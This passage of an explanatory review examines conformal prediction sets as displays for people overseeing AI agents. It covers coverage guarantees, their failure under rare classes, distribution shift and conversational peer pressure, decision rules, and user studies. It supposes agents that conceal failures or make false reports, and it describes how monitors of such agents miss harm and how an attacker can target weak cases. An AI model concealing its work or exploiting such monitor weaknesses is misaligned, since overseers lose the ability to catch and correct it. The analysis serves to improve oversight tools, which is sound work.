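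On the blood–brain data, overall coverage with the single threshold was 90.2%, so anyone who checked only that figure would have found nothing wrong. The last row is rough because each test contained only about 28 toxic compounds, but two other papers report the same pattern. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports that average coverage for the rarer class across 15 datasets was 30.5% with a single threshold and 92.2% with separate ones. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), sets for skin images covered ordinary moles too often and melanoma too rarely while still meeting the overall guarantee.

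Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found that the size of the gap depends on how good the classifier's probabilities are for the rare class, not just on how rare that class is. A probe that reliably assigned a high probability of "harmful" to harmful runs would have no gap, but overseers can't count on having such a probe.

Separate thresholds give class-conditional coverage. The threshold for "harmful" comes only from harmful calibration runs, and the threshold for "benign" only from benign ones. At 90%, about nine of the ten harmful runs get a set that includes "harmful". The same guarantee also allows 10% of the benign runs, which is 99 runs, to get a set without "benign". If every set has exactly one label and the tool makes all the errors it is allowed, the results look like this:

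| | {benign} | {harmful} |
|---|---|---|
| 990 benign runs | 891 | 99 |
| 10 harmful runs | 1 | 9 |

Before seeing a prediction set, the overseer knows that 1% of runs are harmful. A {harmful} set raises that probability to about 8%, because only 9 of the 108 runs that get one are harmful. A {benign} set lowers it to about 0.1%, or one harmful run among 892. A run with a {harmful} set is therefore worth investigating, but it is probably harmless.

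The designer can choose a different error rate for each label. Raising coverage to 99% for benign runs would cut the false alarms to about ten, but it would also loosen the threshold for "benign", so more harmful runs would get {benign, harmful}. Class-conditional coverage also doesn't limit how many benign runs get both labels, so with a weak probe, "harmful" could appear in most sets.

Separate thresholds also require examples of every class. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum as 1/α − 1 examples per class for an error rate of α. If a class has fewer, its threshold becomes infinite and its label goes into every set. For 90% coverage, the minimum is nine harmful runs. If one run in 100 is harmful, someone has to label about 900 runs to find nine.

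A threshold set from nine examples is still unreliable. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues calibrated prediction sets for images of colon tissue on many small samples. With 10 images per sample and a target of 90%, 19% of the samples produced coverage below 85%. That shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per sample. They point out that a hospital calibrates once and then has to use the result. An organisation overseeing agents would have to do the same. If one run in 100 were harmful, it would need about 20,000 labelled runs to collect 200 harmful ones. It could stage harmful runs instead, but the guarantee would then cover real harmful runs only if they resembled the staged ones.

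### Why 90% is not the chance that this set is right

The 90% in a 90% prediction set is how often the method's sets contain the truth across many cases, and the chance for a particular set can be higher or lower. Even specialists sometimes read it as the chance that a particular set contains the truth. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set {B, D} as meaning that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

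Coverage of 90% is an average over many runs, and the chance that a particular set contains the true label can be much higher or lower. The same tool can produce an empty set, which never contains the true label, and a set of every possible label, which always does. In the example of the 1,000 runs, {benign} is right 99.9% of the time and {harmful} 8% of the time, although coverage is 90% in both classes.

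The misreading does more damage when the overseer sees only selected cases, because coverage among selected sets can be much lower than the stated level (*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, 2024). If earlier layers of monitoring pass on only the 108 runs with the set {harmful}, 8% of the sets the overseer sees contain the true label.

A method with 90% coverage for each individual case would solve this, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. For a tool with four labels, the proof goes roughly as follows.

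1. Take a step whose exact activations have no chance of appearing in the calibration data.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only at this step, where chance picks the true label from the four with equal probability. The calibration data look the same in both worlds.
3. A method that promises 90% coverage for every case must keep its promise in the second world. When all four labels are equally likely, it can do so only if its sets for this step contain 90% of the labels on average, or 3.6 out of four.
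4. The method can't tell the worlds apart, so its sets are just as large in the real one.

Tibshirani and colleagues point out that flipping a weighted coin to show all four labels 90% of the time and none the other 10% would do equally well. Strictly, the proof requires that no case recur exactly, but the steps of an agent's work come close to meeting that condition because each follows a different history.

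The result does not apply under some stronger assumptions. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, for example, the textbook prediction interval has the stated coverage for each individual case. But nobody has a comparably trustworthy model of how activations relate to concealment. Designers can also aim for coverage within groups they choose in advance, such as types of task, though this requires more data and may not help the people who use the sets.

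### New tasks and peer pressure

The guarantee also stops applying when new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases, as happened when Gao tried alarm thresholds on new tasks. If harmful runs become ten times as common but otherwise look the same, class-conditional coverage still stays at 90% for each class, because each threshold depends on only one class, but the marginal coverage of the tool that always returns {benign} would fall from 99% to 90%. If an agent starts causing harm in a new way, neither kind of coverage is guaranteed.

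*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested a change that is easier to overlook, in which the questions stay the same and only the conversation around them changes. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model answered each question first alone and then with an invented six-turn conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, gave a mixture of answers, or all gave the right one.

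Hu and Su set the threshold using half of the solo answers and measured coverage on the other half of the questions, repeating this with 2,000 random splits. The table shows the average over three runs of the experiment.

| Other models' answers | Coverage, target 90% | Coverage, target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All wrong | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All right | 94.1% | 99.8% |

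Adding an appeal to authority made little difference. In a broader test of six models on seven types of task, coverage with unanimous wrong answers was 69.8%.

Coverage also fell much further on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at the questions on which it was least confident but whose sets usually still contained the right answer. Coverage on those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker could find vulnerable questions without knowing any answers. Attacking the 10% of questions on which the system reported least confidence cut their coverage from 92% to 52%, but lowered overall coverage only from 90% to 86%. Picking the questions with the largest prediction sets worked almost as well, so a display meant to help overseers can also show an attacker which questions to target.

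A system can be designed to act when its prediction set has one label and ask a person when it has more. The most worrying result for human oversight is that this rule can fail when pressure changes the top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of the cases where Hu and Su saw this change, the combined system's set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested.

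Standard repairs didn't help much. When each model had its own threshold, coverage under pressure was still only 61% for Qwen-7B, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral, though it was 90% for Gemma. A common correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but here the questions were identical, so the weights didn't change. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure did restore 90% coverage for the combined system, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when it was calibrated and used without pressure. Recalibrating also requires the designer to know beforehand what pressure the models will face.

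These sets came from the models' answer probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would fail in the same way. Gemma's results suggest that some models resist the pressure, at least on average. But activations also depend on the whole conversation, and agents that work in teams read one another's messages. If a designer calibrates a probe on agents working alone, the guarantee doesn't extend to the same agents in a team.

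### Four ways to use a set

Even if the guarantee holds, people can draw different conclusions from the same set. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with three possible states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A tool with 95% coverage returns the set {B, C}.

A Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, needs to know how often the tool returns this set in each state. The example doesn't give those rates, so suppose they are 10% in state A, 30% in B and 90% in C. If the tool's other sets are always right, it misses only in that 10% of A cases, which make up 5% of all cases, so its coverage is 95%. Multiplying each rate by the state's starting probability gives 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. This set is therefore right five times in six, or 83% of the time, even though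 the tool's coverage is 95%.

Someone who uses the set to verify a prior guess may treat it as a 95% reliable report that the state is B or C. They split the 95% between B and C in the two-to-one ratio of their starting probabilities and leave 5% for A. Someone who uses the set to narrow the options may drop A and treat B and C as equally likely. A cautious person assigns no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome among the listed states.

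Suppose the overseer must either investigate or stop the agent. Investigating leads to a loss of 1 in states A and B, but 9 in state C, where harm continues during the investigation. Stopping leads to a loss of 6 in A and B, where the agent was doing useful work, and no loss in C.

| How the person uses the set | A | B | C | Loss from investigating | Loss from stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
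| Ignores it | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.3 | 5.0 | investigate |
| Bayesian | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 | stop |
| Verifies a prior guess | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 3.5 | 4.1 | investigate |
| Narrows the options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 | stop |
| Guards against the worst | – | – | – | 9 at worst | 6 at worst | stop |

If asked for the likeliest state, the person who ignores the set would choose A, the verifier would choose B, and the Bayesian would choose C. The person who narrows the options would have to pick at random between B and C.

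Two of the other strategies lead to the same action as the Bayesian's, but only by luck. Suppose the tool returned {B, C} in 90% of B cases and 30% of C cases, instead of the other way round. Its coverage would still be 95%, but the Bayesian would give B a probability of 0.75 and C 0.125, and would investigate. The other strategies would lead to the same actions as before, because they use only the set, the coverage and the starting probabilities. The two that had matched the Bayesian's would therefore still stop the agent when they should investigate it.

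A display could supply the missing information by showing how past cases with the same set turned out. "Of 40 earlier cases with {B, C}, 20 were C" is more useful for a decision than "95% coverage". Hullman and colleagues caution that such records become unreliable as the number of labels grows, because each set has fewer past cases. The number of possible sets rises from 16 with four labels to 1,024 with ten.

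They also observe that a set would not help a person who already knew exactly how the features of a case relate to its outcome. Sets can help only people who lack that knowledge or the time to apply it. Narrowing the options saves a lot of effort when there are 1,000 possible labels, but little when an overseer is choosing among four.

### The case for guarding against the worst

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for the cautious strategy in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They consider people who want the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%, a measure known in finance as value at risk. They prove that if such people know only the set, and its coverage is above 50%, they should choose the action whose worst result across the labels in the set is best. No other rule does better against the least favourable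 data that the coverage guarantee allows.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove a second, more surprising theorem, that even someone who knew the full probabilities could do no better by this measure than a person who applied the cautious rule to well-designed sets. So replacing probabilities with a set needn't lose anything that matters to this kind of decision maker.

The designer has to build the sets around the available actions and their payoffs, though, and the best sets may not consist of the most probable labels. The theorem doesn't apply to the set at the drawer step, {following instructions, unsure}, because that set came from a probability cut-off that ignored how bad concealment would be.

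Value at risk also ignores how bad things get in the remaining 10% of cases, which may be exactly the cases that oversight exists to catch. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider people who want to keep their average loss low. For each action, the highest average loss consistent with the guarantee is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside the set),

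where α is the error rate, and the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. At the drawer step, continuing costs 100 if the agent is concealing something and nothing otherwise, while investigating always costs 5. The cautious rule looks only at the two listed labels and compares 0 with 5, so it recommends continuing. With 90% coverage, Wang and Dobriban's rule gives continuing a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it recommends investigating. If the same set had 99% coverage, the loss from continuing would be 1, and both rules would recommend it.

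This is a better rule for rare and serious harm. In Wang and Dobriban's tests, which included medical diagnosis, sets designed for it led to fewer critical mistakes than the cautious rule did. But the derivation assumes that coverage holds for each individual case, so the rule is an approximation when used with ordinary conformal sets. Overseers also have to think hard about labels that the display leaves out, which is not how people naturally read a list.

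The outcome may also depend on what the overseer does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem with a separate set for each action, containing the likely outcomes if the person takes it. An overseer would then see one set for continuing the run and another for stopping it. Calibrating these sets would be hard, because once someone stops a run, nobody learns how it would have ended.

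### What the overseer knows that the tool doesn't

Organisations usually keep a person in charge because they expect that person to know things the model doesn't. Hullman and colleagues call this private information and argue that it complicates every guarantee. Probabilities that are correct given the model's information can be wrong given everything the person knows. In the extreme case, the model's information is useless and the person could work out the answer from their own, so they would do worse by trusting the model.

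Suppose the agent at the drawer step is instead working on a company's files, and it reports that it has read a folder that the overseer knows a colleague deleted yesterday. Suppose also that, whatever the activations show, an agent that is concealing something is ten times as likely to make a false report like this as one that isn't. If the tool gave a 15% probability of concealment, the overseer could update it using the false report. The odds of concealment would rise from 15:85 to 150:85, which is a probability of 64%. A set that leaves out "concealing" gives the overseer no probability to update. They can trust the set or override it, but they have no principled way to combine it with what they know.

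Hullman and colleagues also consider people who have no private information. A good statistical model will usually make better decisions than these people, so there is little reason to show them anything. Sets are therefore hardest to combine with a person's own knowledge when involving a person is most worthwhile.

### From labels to internal concepts

A yes/no concept such as "concealing" allows only four prediction sets. An overseer can treat {yes} as a flag, {no} as an all-clear, {yes, no} as "unsure" and the empty set as "unusual". But as with the step rewards, a tool with fixed thresholds produces only three of the four. Depending on the thresholds, middling scores either all get {yes, no} or all get the empty set, so an empty set doesn't necessarily mean anything unusual has happened.

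A prediction set for a yes/no concept is a score with two cut-offs. Conformal prediction chooses the cut-offs so that the error rates are known, which is useful, but the overseer still sees only "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The "unsure" answers may be very common. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov got an average set size of 1.75 for clinical-trial toxicity after repairing coverage for the rare class. With two labels, that means at least 75% of the sets contained both. On the cell-stress data, at least 49% did. They count these sets as cases to send to a laboratory. They score a correct label as +1, a wrong one as −5 and a laboratory test as −0.5, so acting on a label beats testing only if the label is right more than 75% of the time. With similar scores, an overseer should investigate the {harmful} sets in the earlier example rather than act on them, because they are right only 8% of the time.

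Sets with several concepts have a different problem. An overseer who sees {failing, concealing} could think that the agent is doing one of these things or that it is doing both. Standard conformal prediction assumes that each case has exactly one true label, so the correct reading is "one of these". But an agent can fail and conceal the failure at the same time. Cresswell and colleagues note that many tasks assume a single true label although several often apply, and suggest sets as a better way to handle those cases. Other readouts of a model's internals, such as the Jacobian lens, list concepts that can be present together, so people used to those readouts would naturally read a prediction set as "all of these".

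The two readings call for different responses. The person overseeing the agent has reason to investigate further if the set means "failing or concealing", but may have reason to stop the agent at once if it means "failing and concealing". A designer can remove the ambiguity by giving each combination its own label: "neither", "failing only", "concealing only" and "both". The set {failing only, both} then means that the agent is failing and may also be concealing something. This works for two concepts, but the number of labels doubles with each added concept, so ten concepts would need 1,024 labels.

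The alternative is a separate yes/no set for each concept. As with sets for the ten steps of a task, the errors add up, and in the worst case ten sets with 90% coverage each would never all be right at once. To guarantee that all ten are right at least 90% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors, each needs 99% coverage. Each concept would then need at least 99 calibration examples of its rarer answer.

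None of this helps if the concept is badly defined, because the guarantee covers only the labels people gave, including any noise in them, as *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out. Suppose ten people review a step, and six call it "concealing" and four don't. If the designer records the majority view, the set {concealing} counts as correct, and the overseer never learns that the reviewers disagreed. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) improves on this by calibrating against the whole spread of expert opinion, so that the sets cover the labels experts would give. That works for a skin condition, which experts can examine, but experts labeling an agent's internal state may all be guessing from the same transcript.

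A yes/no question can also treat two concepts as opposites when the model doesn't represent them that way. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true" and "false", the two directions in the activations were far from exact opposites, so a low score for one didn't mean a high score for the other. They also found that probes trained only to separate true from false gave confident answers on words such as "the" and "city" at the start of a sentence, before there was a claim to judge. A probe for "concealing" could likewise give a confident answer at the first step of a task, before the agent has anything to conceal.

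## Experiments that compare sets with single answers and ranked lists

In each of the four experiments in this section, some participants saw prediction sets while others saw a single answer or a list of fixed length. Three experiments used photographs, which are convenient for testing whether a display helps people decide because researchers can check what a photograph shows. The fourth used heart traces. Sets clearly helped in two experiments and made no difference to accuracy in another. In the remaining one, they helped with some images and hurt with others.

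### Short sets against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues tested 450 people on three tasks involving photographs, proper names and emotions in online comments. Neither the lists of three labels nor the conformal sets showed a ranking or probabilities.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average set size | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage in the test: sets / lists of three | 94.1% / 95.0% | 91.8% / 94.4% | 98.2% / 98.3% |
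| Advantage of sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Advantage of sets over lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Answers chosen from the display: sets / lists of three | 95% / 97% | 92% / 94% | 99% / 99% |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

The advantages are effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy typically varies from person to person. On the emotions, people averaged 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. That difference is about two correct answers in a test of 50, an effect size of 0.4.

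The evidence that sets beat these lists is fairly strong. The p-values for the three tasks were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008, all from one-sided tests. These tests assume that lists couldn't be better than sets, but doubling the p-values to drop that assumption leaves all three below 0.05. Cresswell and colleagues changed the statistical test after registering their plan, and replaced one dataset because it contained too much text in other languages. Neither change is likely to explain the same result in three separate groups of people. The sets also contained the right label slightly less often than the lists did in the test, so higher coverage doesn't explain their advantage.

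The lists were at a disadvantage, though, because they didn't show which answer the model ranked highest. If the model is almost certain that a photograph shows a bottle, the conformal set is {bottle}, so the participant learns the model's top answer. The list might be {candle, bottle, sandal}, and the participant can't tell which of the three is the top answer. Sets improved accuracy most when they contained one label. No group saw only the model's top answer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a set from the benefit of learning that answer. On the emotion task, someone who always copied the top answer would have scored eight points higher than the participants who had the sets.

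Two follow-up tests, with 150 new participants, support the idea that one-label sets account for much of the benefit. In one, Cresswell and colleagues kept the emotion model the same but tuned the conformal method less well, so the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Participants' accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of the same size under both settings, but the less well-tuned method produced fewer one-label sets. The drop in accuracy is only slightly larger than chance variation would produce, and the researchers don't claim it is statistically significant.

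The other test replaced the photograph model with a weaker one whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time. People with sets did much better with the strong model than with the weak one, and the difference was smaller for people with lists of three. A better model produces shorter sets but does not change the length of the lists.

Cresswell and colleagues also compared how often people chose an answer from each display with the coverage stated on screen. The two figures nearly matched for sets, but people chose from lists slightly more often than the stated coverage justified. The researchers suggest that the varying length of sets may help people judge when to trust them. The support for this is thin, because the lists were also more reliable than stated. On the emotions, the stated coverage was 92%, but the lists contained the right label 94.4% of the time and people chose from them 94%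 of the time. Only on the photographs did people choose from lists clearly more often than the lists contained the right label, at 97% compared with 95%.

Emotion sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, but people answered correctly only 59% of the time. In about a third of all cases, they gave a wrong answer even though the set included the right one.

The screen also made it easy to mistake coverage for the chance that a particular set was right. For one comment, it showed a 92% probability that the emotion was admiration, approval or optimism. Cresswell and colleagues caution that the coverage guarantee may not hold for the cases that get large sets.

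Feedback may have limited the damage, because participants saw the correct answer after every response, both in the 20 practice examples and in the test. Those naming photographs had seen 120 correct answers by the end, which gave them plenty of chances to learn how far to trust the sets.

Even so, people didn't fully correct for the model's weaknesses. It was bad at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help. In later trials, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) also found that sets raise accuracy more for some groups than for others.

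Sets had no consistent effect on speed. They made people clearly faster at sorting names, but people without help were fastest on the emotion task. Most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A short list saves some searching, but people still have to read it and compare the labels.

### Long sets against answers with scores

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison with a single answer that Cresswell and colleagues left out. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels arranged in a searchable tree. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw either the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The sets listed labels from most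 to least likely but gave no scores.

Four of each person's 16 images were ordinary photographs like those used to train and calibrate the model. The researchers distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost to represent conditions the model wasn't prepared for. They call these images out-of-distribution, but they are labeled "distorted" in the table.

| | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Set |
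|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Ordinary images | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted images | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

People did far better with any display than with none, but which display they saw made little difference overall. The three-point difference between sets and single answers is about half an image out of 16. On ordinary images, people with sets did no better than the model, whose top answer was right 73% of the time. On distorted images, people with any of the displays did better than the model alone, which was right 52% of the time.

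The averages combine kinds of image that had very different results. Zhang and colleagues classed images as easy or hard by the probability the model gave to the right label, then divided them by whether the model's set was relatively small or large. The table shows the groups where the displays differed most. Its middle column gives the share of images for which each display contained the right label.

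| Images | Average set size | Right label present: one / ten / set | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 40% / 100% / 90% | similar to one answer | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 and 28.1 | 100% / 100% / 100% | about 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 0% / 60% / 90% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
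| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 10% / 20% / 90% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

(The 38% follows from the study's figure for all distorted images, since each person saw equal numbers from each group.)

On the easy distorted images, the model's top answer was always right, so the best policy was to accept it. People shown a single answer came within about ten points of perfect accuracy, and people shown sets were about ten points less accurate than that. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy was similar with the smaller sets, which averaged only five labels but still did worse than lists of ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores shown with the lists helped people pick the right label. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group saw sets with scores.

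Sets did best on hard distorted images, where the model's top answer was almost always wrong. When the sets were relatively small, people who saw them got 45% right, compared with 36% for people who saw ten answers and 17% for people who saw one. People with no help got 24%, so seeing a single wrong answer lowered accuracy.

When the sets were largest, at about 91 labels, people using them were again more accurate than people using the other displays, but people without any advice were just as accurate. Lists of ten contained the right label for only one image in five and lowered accuracy by 22 points compared with no advice. A single answer was wrong even more often but lowered accuracy by only 11 points. Zhang and colleagues found that people given one obviously wrong answer were more inclined to use the search tool, whereas people given ten answers may have assumed that the right one was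 among them.

The participants' behaviour fits that explanation. On the distorted images, 48% of participants with sets always chose an answer from the display, compared with 25% with lists of ten and 3% with a single answer. Most sets contained the right label, so this reliance was often justified. It would have led to more mistakes if the sets had left out the right label as often as the lists did.

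The trial didn't test sets that unreliable, because coverage was unusually high on the distorted images it used. Sets contained the right label for 95% of the 40 distorted images in the trial, but for only about 80% of the full collection of images with these distortions. Lists of ten contained it for about 70% of both, so the sets' advantage was 25 points in the trial and about 10 in the collection. Jessica Hullman (2024) writes in *conformal prediction and people* that she and her co-authors would ideally have tested cases where the stated coverage was false, and she describes the task as low-stakes and a little contrived.

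The results for each group in the second table, except the easy distorted one, come from only ten images. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between images, so its error margins are too narrow for predicting how people would do on new photographs. People without help got 24% of the hard distorted images right when the model's sets were smaller and 52% when they were larger. Zhang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this difference, but a few unusually recognisable pictures among the ten could be enough to cause it.

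The trial also contained many more difficult images than ordinary use would. In the full collection, more than half of the ordinary photographs had sets with at most one label, but in the trial the sets for ordinary photographs averaged about 20 labels. That made sense for studying how people use long sets, but it means the overall figure of 66% doesn't predict how people would do on a typical batch of photographs.

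### Cardiologists, and a warning from a small trial

In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested a task that, unlike naming an object in a photograph, requires special training. They asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity in which the signs of different conditions overlap. One group received a single suggested diagnosis, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses.

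Sets improved diagnostic accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means the average cardiologist given sets was more accurate than about 70% of those given single answers. But because the sample was small, the true effect on complex cases could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.0, assuming the groups were equal in size and each cardiologist contributed one overall score.

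This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which researchers simulate the system that participants believe they are using. The simulated advice may not have the same errors as advice from a real conformal tool. The advantage of sets in such a study depends on how often the simulated single answer is wrong while the simulated set contains the right diagnosis. A real tool might have the same pattern of errors, but its designer would have to show this.

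The study with cardiologists had far fewer participants than the trials with 450 and 600 people, but it resembles oversight more closely because cardiologists have knowledge that the tool may lack and deal with conditions that are hard to tell apart. The study suggests that sets can help trained people with difficult cases, but it needs to be repeated with a working model.

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports an earlier trial with only 15 people per group. Participants labelled images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, using either the model's top answer or a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time. With groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation, which is larger than any difference that Cresswell and colleagues found between sets and lists of three.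 It therefore gives little evidence on whether sets affect accuracy.

People with sets were no more accurate than people with single answers, but they gave the model an average trust rating of 8.0, against 5.9. The extra trust might have been good if single answers had made people too suspicious, though the equal accuracy gives no sign of that. Zhang and colleagues asked people what they would pay to use the display they had been given again, and found no similar preference for sets. The averages were $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.70 for one.

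The most useful result for oversight comes from the images whose sets contained only wrong labels. People answered with a wrong label from the set about 93% of the time. These answers came from too few people and images to give a precise rate. The researchers also picked the images by hand, which, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, breaks the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee needs. Still, the result shows that people can easily follow a set that leaves out the true label, even when they could have seen from the photograph that something was wrong.

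### Why the results differ

Cresswell and colleagues' title says that conformal sets improve decisions, but Zhang and colleagues found that the sets sometimes make decisions worse. Most of the disagreement arises because the two experiments tested different questions.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Average set size | 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the task | 2.6 to 90.8, depending on the kind of image |
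| What the sets competed with | three labels, without ranking or scores | one or ten labels, with scores |
| Information in the sets | labels only | labels in order of likelihood |
| Coverage compared with the lists | nearly equal | equal on easy images, much higher on hard distorted ones |
| Choice of cases | random, with every label equally common | selected for difficulty and set size |
| Feedback | right answer after every response | running total of earnings |

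Whether people see the model's confidence scores probably matters a great deal. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, the length of the set was the only sign of how sure the model was, so people given lists of three had none. Zhang and colleagues showed a score beside each answer to people given one or ten answers, so sets no longer had that advantage. Sets did worse than these scored answers on easy images, where the scores were a good guide, and better on hard, distorted images, where the model's confidence was misleading. But the two trials differ in too many other ways to show how much of the change came from the scores.

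Set size also matters, because a set that excludes most of the possible labels may still be too long to help. The average set in the photograph task had 1.68 labels out of 20, and the largest sets in Zhang and colleagues' trial averaged 90.8 out of 1,000. Both rule out about 91% of the labels, but a person can check one or two labels at a glance, while checking 91 takes much longer.

Harder cases also tend to produce longer sets, so lower accuracy with long sets doesn't prove that their length caused the errors. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately lengthening emotion sets while keeping the model and the kind of comment the same. Accuracy still fell, but both the increase in length and the drop in accuracy were small.

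Sets also had an advantage on hard distorted images because they can grow when the model is unsure, so they still included the right label when lists of one and ten labels no longer did. A list of 30 labels with the same coverage might have helped just as much. Cresswell and colleagues gave both displays nearly the same coverage, so their design is a better test of whether varying the length helps in itself. Zhang and colleagues' design is more useful for learning what happens when a tool with a fixed display is used on unfamiliar cases.

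Feedback may also have played a part. People who see the right answer after every response learn when to trust a set. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $0.25 for each correct label and kept a running total on the screen. Participants could have used the total to work out whether their last answer was right, but not what the right answer was.

Hullman and colleagues warn against generalising from a single experiment on how people use prediction sets. In the four experiments here, whether sets helped depended on what they replaced. People did better with short sets than with an unranked list of three answers, and better with simulated sets than with a single diagnosis when reading complex heart traces. On images the model handled well, they did at least as well with a single answer and its score as with a set.

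### What carries over to oversight

An overseer is in some respects like the participants in these trials. Both have a tool that is often right but sometimes confidently wrong, both have their own evidence to compare with its output, and both find some cases much harder than others. An overseer may also face situations the tool wasn't prepared for, like the distorted photographs. The trials give good reason to expect that an overseer will often choose from the labels displayed, even when all of them are wrong.

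The likely benefits carry over less well to oversight. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people without help had to find the right name among 1,000, and a display could help by suggesting a name they hadn't thought of. That probably explains much of the jump from 41% to over 60%. An overseer choosing among "following instructions", "unsure", "concealing" and "other" already knows all four names, so a set can only help them decide which to take seriously.

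People looking at a photograph can also check each suggestion against the picture. If the set is {bottle, candle}, they can look for a wick. In the photograph trials, a good part of a set's value came from people being able to pick the right answer from it. An overseer given the set {unsure, concealing} can reread what the agent wrote and check its actions, but an agent that is concealing something may leave a record that looks just like honest confusion. The set narrows the possibilities but doesn't give the overseer a way to choose between them.

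Overseers also have less chance to learn from experience. In Cresswell and colleagues' test, participants saw the correct answer after each response. An overseer who stops an agent may never find out what it would have done next, and one who lets a harmful step through may not hear about it for weeks, if ever. The close match between reliance and coverage in that test may therefore result from conditions that oversight can't reproduce.

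These experiments differ most from agent oversight in how common the problem cases are. Cresswell and colleagues made every label equally common, so each kind of object made up 5% of the photographs. If one agent run in 100 is harmful, a trial in which 50 people each judge 50 runs would contain only 25 harmful ones, too few to measure precisely how often people catch them. Researchers could add more harmful runs, but participants would then learn to expect harm more often than real overseers do.

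*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert identifying species from prediction sets, using two collections of plant and animal photographs in which some species are common and many are rare. The expert chose the right species whenever the set contained it, so their accuracy on each species, common or rare, was exactly the sets' coverage for that species. Similarly, if sets for harmful runs include "harmful" only 4% of the time, an overseer who relies on the sets in this way will catch 4% of those runs, however skilled they are.

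In the same simulation, accuracy on the worst-served species improved when the scores accounted for how common each species was, while accuracy on the best-served species fell only slightly. Designers of oversight tools could do something similar. But simulated people follow their rules perfectly, and real people would also have to deal with the extra false alarms.

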